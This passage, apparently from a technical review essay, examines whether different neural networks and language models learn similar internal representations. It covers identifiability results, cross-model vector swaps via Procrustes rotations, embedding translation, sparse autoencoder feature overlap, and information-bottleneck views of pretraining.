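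The construction starts with a model that places the output vectors of all labels at the same distance ρ from the origin. A second model uses the same positions but assigns them to different labels, and moves each input's vector so that it stays beside the vector of its correct label. As ρ grows, both models give the correct label a probability close to 1, so which other labels are nearby has little effect on their predictions.

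| Length ρ of the output vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of representations (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This doesn't contradict Roeder's theorem, which requires the divergence to be exactly zero. In the construction, the divergence approaches zero but never reaches it, and the representations stay as different as before.

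For example, suppose two models both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9999 after "The capital of France is". The first gives "Lyon" 0.00009 and "banana" 0.00001, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0002, but the log-ratio of "Lyon" to "banana", which the proof of Roeder's theorem relies on, is 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second.

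It is less clear whether this happens in trained models. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on ten kinds of object. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same test error, but the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly equal. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, and in a separate experiment wider networks learned more similar representations. The construction for training data assumes that each input has only one correct label. Text should leave less freedom, because many contexts have several plausible continuations, and a word that is improbable in one context is likely in another.

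A follow-up by largely the same team, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identifies a kind of closeness that is enough. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities. If two models' logits are close on average, their last-layer representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits, but only if no probability falls below some minimum τ:

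$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of $d_{\text{KL}}$ at least 23 million. The limit is therefore too loose to be useful for language models.

The difference matters when one model learns to imitate another. The team trained a teacher to recognise 33 kinds of bird and to represent attributes such as crest colour. Students that learned to match its probabilities identified the birds well, but a linear formula could predict the attributes from their representations only slightly better than chance. Students that learned to match its logits kept much more of this information. They also had the smaller KL divergence, so less successful training may partly explain why the students that matched probabilities lost the attributes.

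### Equal outputs with different internals

All the results on predictions so far concern the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends them to inner layers, where representations must nearly agree up to a rotation and a shift. This assumes that the later layers don't stretch or shrink small differences too much, and the less they do, the closer the agreement must be. If later layers discard a distinction, we can't tell from the outputs how an earlier layer represented it.

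Kumar and colleagues' two networks, which draw the same skull with very different internal representations, are consistent with this. They don't predict tokens, and they output only a colour for each pixel, which is too little to determine a long internal vector. One of them also came from an evolutionary search, so a theorem about gradient descent would not cover it. Equal outputs show that both networks have what Kumar and colleagues call an adequate representation, which solves the task, but not that either has an ideal one, which also keeps independent features separate.

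*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the gap as one between observation and intervention. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when someone changes an internal value. For example, changing one number might move only the skull's jaw in the first network but distort several features in the second.

Steering a language model is an intervention of this kind. If two models make identical predictions and Roeder's conditions hold, steering transfers exactly at the last layer. Adding v to the first model's vector has the same effect on predictions as adding Av to the second's, because $A f(x) + A v = A(f(x) + v)$. Identical predictions alone don't guarantee this in earlier layers, where researchers usually add steering vectors.

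## Whether one language model can use another's representations

Roeder's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models, so whether one model can use another's vectors has to be tested experimentally. The direct test is to insert a translated vector from one model into the middle of another's computation and check whether the output changes as expected.

A high similarity score doesn't show that one model can use another's representations. The score averages over all the differences between two sets of representations, and a model's later layers may depend on one small difference. Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two small language models from the same family. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. But inserting them while the larger model worked on multi-step reasoning problems didn't improve its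 performance. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves a mismatch of √(1 − 0.97²), or 24 per cent of the vector's length, which may have contained the useful information. Or the smaller model may have had nothing useful to pass on.

### The Stanford swap experiment

A language model given the prompt "The capital of Germany is" normally answers "Berlin". In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Vivien Cheng, Jerry Liu, Morris Yau and Chris Ré of Stanford University try to change such answers with vectors from other models. They take the vector that a donor model computes at the word "France", rotate and rescale it, and put it in place of the recipient model's vector at "Germany". The swap succeeds if the recipient then answers "Paris".

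The design assumes that models recall facts by lookup. On this account, the early and middle layers build a vector at the last token of the subject, and later layers use it as a key to retrieve the answer from the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues swap only the key, so the recipient should still have to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights, as long as the donor's vector identifies France and doesn't yet contain the answer.

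The map from donor to recipient is

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

where $z_A$ is the donor's key, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average keys, R is a rotation and s is a single number that sets the overall size. Finding the rotation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966, as *Rotate2Think* (2026) recounts. Subtract the averages, write the keys as the columns of two matrices, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, and compute

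$$Z_B Z_A^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = UV^{\top}, \qquad s = \frac{\|Z_B\|}{\|Z_A\|}$$

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes (Σ) and another rotation. R is the same product without the stretch. The size ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of Z's squared entries.

With two dimensions and four countries, one can do this by hand. The keys below already have the averages subtracted.

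| Country | Donor's key | Recipient's key | Donor's key after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Japan | (−2, 0) | (1, −3) | (0, −4) |
| Egypt | (0, 1) | (−4, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Peru | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Multiplying out gives

$$Z_B Z_A^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -6\\ 12 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0\\ 0 & 6\end{pmatrix}$$

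so V is the identity and R is a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The squared entries add up to 10 for the donor and 40 for the recipient, so s = √(40/10) = 2. Now suppose that the donor's average key is (3, 5), the recipient's is (10, 0), and the donor's key for France, which played no part in the fitting, is (4, 6). Subtracting the average gives (1, 1), the quarter turn gives (−1, 1), doubling gives (−2, 2), and adding the recipient's average gives (8, 2). This is the vector that replaces "Germany".

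A rotation is less restrictive in real models than it sounds, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters. Cheng and colleagues fitted each rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts, so they tested it on subjects they had left out of the fitting, as in the example. They used a third set of subjects to choose the layers for the swap. The tests covered 20 donor-recipient pairs drawn from 12 language models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and each pair was tested only on facts that both models could recall.

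Swaps using another model's vectors had a median success rate of 41 per cent, and all 20 pairs fell between 34 and 46 per cent. Controls such as random rotations reached at most 2.2 per cent. Recipients often kept their old answers even when they received their own vectors. Those swaps had a median success rate of 55 per cent, presumably because a single vector at a single layer doesn't contain everything a model uses about a subject. The donors' vectors were between 60 per cent (from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-1.5B) and 93 per cent (from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B) as effective as the recipient's own.

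Pairs of models from the same family did only slightly better than other pairs. The median was 43 per cent for the nine pairs within a family and 40 per cent for the other eleven. These results are not independent, because 12 of the 20 pairs include Llama-3.1-8B. The small difference makes a shared design an unlikely explanation, but shared training data remains a possible one.

More flexible maps seldom did better.

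| Map | Pairs where it beat the rotation | No significant difference | Pairs where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (any linear map, with a penalty on large entries) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| The same, with its output rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |

Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions towards the average, and rescaling them removed most of its disadvantage against the rotation. Much of the rotation's lead therefore seems to come from giving vectors the right length. A rotation is enough for these swaps, but the true relation between two models could include some stretching.

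Rotations also work in sequence. Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of rotating from A to C directly. If A and B shared one part of their structure, and B and C a different part, the two-step route should have lost much more accuracy. Rotations between 256 principal components of each model kept 74 per cent of the full accuracy, so much of the structure that the swap depends on lies in a small part of the space.

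Cheng and colleagues also studied what they call dark memories, facts that a model stores but fails to recall. A donor's rotated key recovered 18 per cent of them, compared with at most 1.1 per cent for the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Some recall failures may therefore come from a poor key rather than missing knowledge.

### Whether the swap validates the Platonic hypothesis

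Two days after the Stanford team published its results, the AI researcher Andrew Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that they mean neural networks "are converging on the same neurons" and that companies spend billions on training near-copies of one AI. If so, he wrote, transplanting neurons could make training much cheaper, and progress will probably level off once models have learned all the concepts there are.

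Trask has a point about the kind of evidence, because an inflated similarity score can't make a model answer "Paris". The swaps show that at least some of the similarity between language models is real and usable. But his conclusions go well beyond the experiment. The team replaced one vector at a time rather than moving neurons between models, and the recipient retrieved the answer with its own weights. The main test also left out any fact that only one of the two models could recall, so it doesn't measure how much of their knowledge overlaps. Nothing in the experiment supports his suggestion that 99.99 per cent of training duplicates what earlier models already contain.

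The experiment also does not show convergence, which would require transfer to improve as models improve. In the three pairs that include the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, 35, 39 and 45 per cent of swaps succeeded. In the three that include the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 38, 39 and 43 per cent did. There is no sign of a trend, though six pairs are too few to rule one out.

The Platonic hypothesis also covers networks trained on different kinds of data, but all 12 models here learned from text. They are small compared with current leading systems, and the only task was factual recall, where a single vector can identify the subject. Reasoning may not transfer as easily, given the results for the two Pythia models.

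### Translation without matched examples

Cheng and colleagues needed thousands of matched keys to fit a rotation. But if two spaces have the same shape, it should be possible to find the rotation from the shape alone.

Researchers first tried this with word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that vectors learned separately from different human languages have similar arrangements, and they used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between two languages. By 2017 Conneau, Lample and colleagues could align the vectors without a dictionary. Their method, described in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), adjusts the vectors of one language until a program called the discriminator can no longer distinguish them from the other language's vectors.

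Several of these early studies found that rotations retrieve translations better than unrestricted linear maps. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports the same for transformers each trained on a single language. Without a map, the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the right translation 0.2 per cent of the time. After one rotation, fitted on matched examples, it did so 88.7 per cent of the time. A general linear map and a small neural network came closer to the target vectors on average, with errors of 0.44 and 0.46 against 0.69 for the rotation, but retrieved fewer translations. Unlike a rotation, both maps can distort the angles between vectors.

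Whole texts are harder to match than words, because vocabulary is limited and most words have a counterpart in the other language, while two collections of texts may have no text in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless translated between text encoders in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Text encoders turn a passage into one vector, mainly for search. They commonly learn by contrasting related and unrelated texts, so they are closer than ordinary language models to the idealised learner in Huh's derivation.

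Their program, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two encoders, computed from different texts. It learns to translate both sets into a shared space and out again, subject to four requirements:

1. A discriminator can't tell translated vectors from real ones.
2. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space comes back unchanged.
3. So does a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
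4. Inner products between vectors survive the translation.

The first requirement alone is not enough, because a program could produce realistic vectors and still assign the wrong one to each text. For one pair of encoders, dropping either the third or the fourth requirement lowered the share of correct matches from 91 per cent to zero.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by checking whether the nearest real vector came from the same text. Three of their encoders were built from the same base model, BERT, and the vectors from these encoders matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time without translation, so only pairs with different base models test the method.

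| Texts | Candidates | Correct matches, different base models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

Similarity scores were also misleading for the medical records. Translations from the encoder Granite to the encoder GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct vectors on Wikipedia answers and 0.85 on medical records, but the share of correct matches was 95 per cent for the Wikipedia answers and 8 per cent for the medical records. The medical records are probably so alike that an approximately correct vector is close to many of them.

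Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, was also less reliable. The match rate ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent, even on the kind of text used in training.

The method was unstable, too. With related encoders, 14 of 15 training runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in a fixed time, but with unrelated ones only 3 of 15 did, and the published results come from the best of several runs. That could have meant that unrelated encoders have little in common. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that the fault lay mostly with the training method. His version works as follows:

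1. Sort each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters.
2. Match the clusters of one encoder to those of the other by comparing how similar the clusters are among themselves.
3. Describe each text by its similarity to the matched cluster centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 texts from the other encoder that have the most similar descriptions.
4. Fit a Procrustes rotation to these rough pairs, apply it, find better pairs and fit again.

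To reduce errors, Dar repeats the first two steps 30 times and combines the results. The final map is an average of rotations, so it is linear and nearly a rotation. It found the correct match for 96 to 100 per cent of texts in all 20 translations between five encoders. Each run used 60,000 texts and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec had needed two million texts and one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of encoders, the method needed 30 clusters and still occasionally matched only around 90 per cent of texts correctly.

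Dar repeated only the main experiment and did not retest the poor results on medical records. In both studies, the two collections came from the same source, so they covered much the same topics. Clusters would presumably be harder to match between, say, a collection of recipes and one of court rulings.

For privacy, these results mean that stored text vectors can expose sensitive information about the original texts, even when the encoder is unknown.

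### Whether individual features recur

A rotation carries over a whole vector without showing what the vector consists of. To find out whether two models also share the parts, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a long list of features. The rebuilt vector is

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the direction of feature i, $z_i \ge 0$ is its strength and b is a constant. A list may contain 16,384 features, but training keeps all but a few, perhaps 64, at zero for any one token. Features therefore tend to specialise. One may respond to percentage signs, another to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

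In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) looked for features that recur in different language models. They paired features that were active on the same tokens, so they could only compare models that split text in the same way. Then they compared how the directions of the paired features were arranged in each model. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a score that ignores both rotation and stretching reached 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares distances, reached only 0.195, although random pairs scored close to zero. The features therefore correspond much better when the comparison allows for stretching.

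The high score applies only to the minority of feature pairs that Lan and colleagues kept after filtering. They removed features that responded to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no keyword in common among the tokens that activated them most strongly, and cases where several features had the same partner. In most comparisons, 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs remained.

Features without a match in another model may not be peculiar to their own model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found nearly as much disagreement between autoencoders trained on a single model. They trained the autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted two features as shared if a one-to-one matching algorithm paired them and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.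 By this standard, two runs on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two runs with a longer list of features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a model's vectors, rather than the list of features that the model "truly" uses. Longer feature lists increased the disagreement, longer training reduced it, and an older type of autoencoder was more consistent.

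Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run. A smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoders' reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about fragments of words than about meaning.

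The unstable features didn't recur, but the region of space they covered did. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional region with features along its axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another describes the same region with features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest cosine between a feature of the first run and one of the second is 2/3, just below the threshold of 0.7, so the runs would appear to have nothing in common. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between runs is of this kind.

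Comparing lists of features can underestimate what models share. A better test is to use one model's autoencoder on another. *Features of SAEs are universal* does this with copies of a model trained from different random starts. When the autoencoder from one copy was applied directly to the other, it rebuilt the other's vectors worse than guessing their average would. After a single Procrustes rotation to align the two copies' vectors, it accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variation in Pythia models.

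*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes this further by using one autoencoder, with a single list of 32,768 features, for several language models. Each model has adapters that translate its vectors into a common space and back. The autoencoder was trained on four models and allowed 32 active features at a time. When two of the models processed the same text, about 24 of their 32 active features were the same. The overlap was just as high with a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder. Some overlap is expected because the adapters are meant to bring the models' vectors together, but two random sets of 32 features would almost never share one.

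## What training compresses, and when models come to agree

Features may recur across language models because they all compress similar text, and good compressions of the same thing may have to be alike. But "compression" has two meanings in this debate. The first is using a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits without losing anything. The second is the only one that directly concerns representations. Each vector inside the model summarizes the text so far, and that summary can leave things out.

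### Prediction as lossless compression

A predictor can be used to shorten a text by giving probable words short codes. The best code uses −log₂ p bits for a word that the model gave probability p, so a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a word with probability 1/8 takes 3. This length is the usual training error, measured in bits, so training also minimises the average code length.

The standard method is arithmetic coding. Suppose a text consists of two words, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, keeps the half that belongs to the first word, and then keeps the eighth of that half that belongs to the second. The remaining interval is 1/16 wide, and identifying it takes 4 bits, 1 for the first word and 3 for the second. The receiver runs the same model, works out the same intervals and reads off the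 words. As *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) notes, the model, tokenizer and settings must be identical at both ends, or the receiver will not recover the original text.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, could compress images and audio. The model reduced patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recordings of speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2 7B reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, but with the model's weights included, the total is about 14 times the size of the original. The size of the weights matters less the more text one compresses.

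Models that compress text into fewer bits also tend to be more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how many bits per character 31 models needed to encode recent web text, code and mathematics papers. The correlation between bits per character and the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks was about −0.95.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, October 2026) proved that a good compressor must contain a good predictor if the compressor preserves order, meaning that a text that comes earlier in the dictionary also gets an earlier code. One can convert such a compressor into a next-token predictor that is at least as good, and convert a predictor into such a compressor using at most two extra bits per text. Preserving order gives texts that begin with the same words neighbouring codes, so a quick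 search can find how much of the space of codes each possible next word takes up. That share serves as the word's probability.

Without the condition, the equivalence probably fails. For example, a file might contain a million random-looking digits followed by the short password from which a program generated them. A compressor can read to the end and store only the password. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to guess the digits before it reaches the password and can hardly do better than chance. This counterexample works only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers widely believe.

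How well a model compresses text depends only on the probabilities it assigns, so two models could compress every text equally well and still arrange their internal vectors differently, as the results on equal predictions showed.

### The information bottleneck

Lossy compression discards information on purpose. Conklin (2026) explains in *i am, myself, a lossy compression* that a JPEG file leaves out fine variations in colour because the eye hardly notices them. A language model would similarly discard details of the context that don't help to predict what comes next.

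Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this idea into mathematics. Let X be the context, Y what follows it and Z the representation. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about X, on average. The best representation minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

The first term penalizes retaining information about the context, and the second rewards information about what follows. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Because Z is computed from X alone, it can never contain more information about Y than about X.

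Suppose there are eight equally likely contexts, four with a singular subject ("The dog", "My car") and four with a plural one ("The dogs", "My cars"). It takes 3 bits to specify which context occurred. If the next word is always "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, predicting it requires only the 1 bit that records whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Total cost at β = 2 |
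|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all eight contexts apart | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps only singular or plural | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Keeps nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second representation is the best. Two models that both learn it will group the contexts the same way, even if one places the groups at 0 and 1 and the other places them at (5, 2) and (−3, 7).

The principle determines only the grouping. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates, so it does not determine distances. Even perfect compression would therefore not be enough to produce the shared distances that Huh and colleagues expect.

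### When the best compression is not unique

Models can even differ in how they group contexts. Suppose the next word now depends on tense as well as number, so that "is", "are", "was" and "were" are equally likely, and the representation has room for only one bit. One model may keep the number of the subject and another the tense. Each representation holds one bit about the context and provides one bit about the next word, which is the most it can provide. Both are therefore optimal, but neither contains the information that the other keeps.

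This kind of tie is common when the context determines the next word. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) shows that in this case, at β = 1, every representation that keeps only information about the output is optimal. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that similar problems persist approximately when the input almost determines the output. Real text usually leaves several continuations open, so exact ties should be rarer. But hardly any two real contexts predict exactly the same continuations, so there are no ready-made groups like the singulars and plurals. To save space, a model has to give up some useful information, and two models may give up different information.

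Networks that share the relevant information don't necessarily have similar distances either. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes two networks that compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Both are correct, but their tables of distances are negatively correlated.

The training procedure may remove some of this freedom. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli prove in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) that two networks trained in the same environment have identical tables of similarities if learning finds the smallest weights that solve the task. In their simulations, networks that started with small random weights ended up with nearly identical tables, but those that started with large ones did not. These networks agreed because of a preference for small weights, which is different from a preference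 for discarding information.

### Measuring compression in large models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining a language model is lossy compression in the bottleneck's sense. To test this, they had to estimate mutual information for vectors with thousands of numbers. Their procedure works on one layer at a time:

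1. Scale every vector to length 1, and pick 100 random reference points on the same sphere.
2. Divide each vector's weight among the reference points, with most going to the nearest.
3. Average these weights over all the tokens in a sample of web text. The entropy of the result measures how widely the vectors spread. Dividing by the largest possible value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Do the same for each token separately, for example for all occurrences of "bank".

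The information about the input is the overall spread minus the average spread within a token:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(Z \mid X = x)$$

Suppose there are four reference points and the vectors as a whole use all four equally. Their spread is 2 bits, or 1 after scaling. If the vectors for each token use only two points, equally, the spread within a token is 1 bit, or 0.5 after scaling, and the information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers average over layers to get the final figure. For I(Y;Z), they group the vectors by the next token. They also repeat both estimates with groups defined by two, three or four tokens.

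They then divide I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z). A ratio of 1 would mean that all the information the model keeps about the input helps predict what follows. The true limit on this ratio is too hard to compute for natural language and may be below 1, so a model with a lower ratio could already be optimal.

Most of the results come from OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published versions saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the input and the output rose at first. Then, as the prediction error began to level off, information about the input fell and the ratio moved towards 1. This slow second phase took up most of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on two other collections of text.

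When Conklin and colleagues counted only single tokens, the model lost information about the input but kept its information about the output, as the theory predicts. With groups of three or four tokens, it lost both. The researchers suspect this is because longer stretches of text before and after a given point are similar, so it's hard to compress one without the other. But the model's predictions were still improving, so the estimate evidently misses some of the information those predictions depend on.

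The ratio was closer to 1 for longer groups, but this may be partly an artefact. A three-token sequence that occurs only once in the sample matches only one vector. When this is true of the sequences on both sides of a position, the two estimates are equal, regardless of what the model has learned. The researchers found that their three-token estimates stabilised after about 5,000 samples, but stable estimates can still have this bias.

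### Small models and benchmark scores

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model completed the first phase but not the second. It oscillated and drifted slowly away from the limit. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to get close to the limit, despite being trained on 11 trillion tokens. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress.

The pattern is reversed in Pythia, an older family, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The researchers note that Pythia models trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo 2 model. A small model may be able to compress a small amount of data, while a large one may need more data before it starts compressing. Seven billion parameters is therefore unlikely to be a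 fixed threshold.

The team also compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks.

| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the input token | −0.38 |
| Information about the output token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The last row measures how well a model's vectors separate answers people preferred from answers they rejected. The ratio predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. It did not predict scores in following precise instructions (0.07), but information about preferences did (0.39). Better models also used less of their representations for the current token and more for the few tokens before it.

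These associations are real, but models from one family are not independent cases, and a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Huang and colleagues found a much stronger correlation between benchmark scores and plain bits per character, though with different models and benchmarks. How well a model predicts may therefore be a better indicator of its abilities than how economically it represents the context.

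Conklin and colleagues also found that models from different families end up with similar amounts of input and output information, and infer that they converge to a similar information structure. I don't think this follows. The model that keeps number and the model that keeps tense have the same two amounts but share no information. To find out whether real models keep the same information, one has to compare their vectors item by item, as the similarity scores do.

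### The dispute over forgetting

The two phases were controversial before anyone looked for them in language models. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a deep network first fits its training data and then compresses its inputs, and that this compression lets it generalise. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks. Conklin and colleagues report that Saxe, Bansal and others then showed that compression can depend on the function a network applies to each unit's output, and that Goldfeld's team showed that networks can generalise without compressing.

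The activation function affects the information estimate because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output into bins. Some functions squash large values to just below 1, so as a network's weights grow, more inputs fall into the same bin. The estimate then drops, even though the exact values still differ. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes the later view that such estimates track how vectors cluster and need not reflect a true loss of information.

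The 100 reference points are a softer version of the same bins, so this objection applies to the new results too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts produce different hidden states, and that the prompt can be recovered from them. If so, a language model with exact arithmetic loses no information about its prompt, and "forgetting" must mean that some differences become too small to detect at the chosen resolution. This can still affect representational similarity, because clustering changes which items are close to each other.

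Even fairly coarse tests detect plenty of information that a model doesn't need for its task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "is there a blue sphere?" They trained linear classifiers on the models' internal vectors at the point where the answer begins. The classifiers could identify the colours, materials and number of the other objects almost perfectly. The output scores for a model's most likely answers also reliably revealed the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned.

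The information may persist partly because a transformer's layers add to the vector they receive, so it stays unless a later layer removes it. A general-purpose model also has to answer questions that aren't known in advance. Details that don't matter for one answer may matter for the next, so it is unclear which target Y the model should compress for. The experiment shows that the information is available, but not that the models use it.

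Retained detail is a problem for the argument that models come to agree. If models kept only what prediction requires, and the best summary were unique, they would have to group contexts in the same way. But the bottleneck principle doesn't determine how models should arrange the extra information they keep.

### When similarity appears

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla tracked the similarity between several pairs of networks during training. Vision networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts reached nearly all of their eventual similarity within the first pass through the data, well before their accuracy levelled off. If compression made models agree, their similarity should have kept rising through the long compression phase.

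For language models, the team used pairs of everyday sentences to compare copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starts. Similarity between the copies' representations, measured after the best rotation, rose quickly, peaked at around 8 to 10 billion training tokens, then stayed level or fell slightly, while prediction kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. After training, a rotation matched the copies almost as well as an unrestricted linear map did, consistent with the Stanford team's results from swapping vectors between much larger models.

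Kapoor and colleagues conclude that similarity comes mainly from input statistics and network design, and count this against the idea that models agree because few solutions perform well. The timing is less decisive than it sounds, because one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million photographs and 8 billion tokens of text already involve many tasks. Still, if better performance kept narrowing the range of possible representations, similarity should keep rising, at least slowly. The researchers acknowledge that their scores may miss subtler changes late in training.

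*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found similar timing when comparing two network designs, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) on 10,000 tokens. The networks were Pythia-1.4B, a transformer, and Mamba-1.4B, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens. After 5,000 training steps (about 4 per cent of the total, or roughly 10 billion tokens), Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched those of the finished Mamba about as well as they ever would. This shows that much of Pythia's lasting structure formed early, but the study can't show when Mamba's neighbourhoods formed because no intermediate versions of Mamba were available.

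The broad shape of Pythia's space took longer to settle, about 25 per cent of training, and never came to resemble Mamba's. Pythia's vectors vary mostly along one direction, while Mamba's spread more evenly. CKA scores corrected for this difference were low over general web text but much higher among facts of one kind, such as capitals. Wu and Khosla, however, found that language models agree most on the broad arrangement of sentences. The two studies used different items and scores, so it's hard to tell how much of the contrast is due to Mamba's design.

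### Models that improve and drift apart

Agreement between outputs develops differently. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five random starts for each size. They measured agreement with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, and found four phases.

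| Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Common tokens, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Increasingly what the context suggests | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Predictions that draw more on distant context | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

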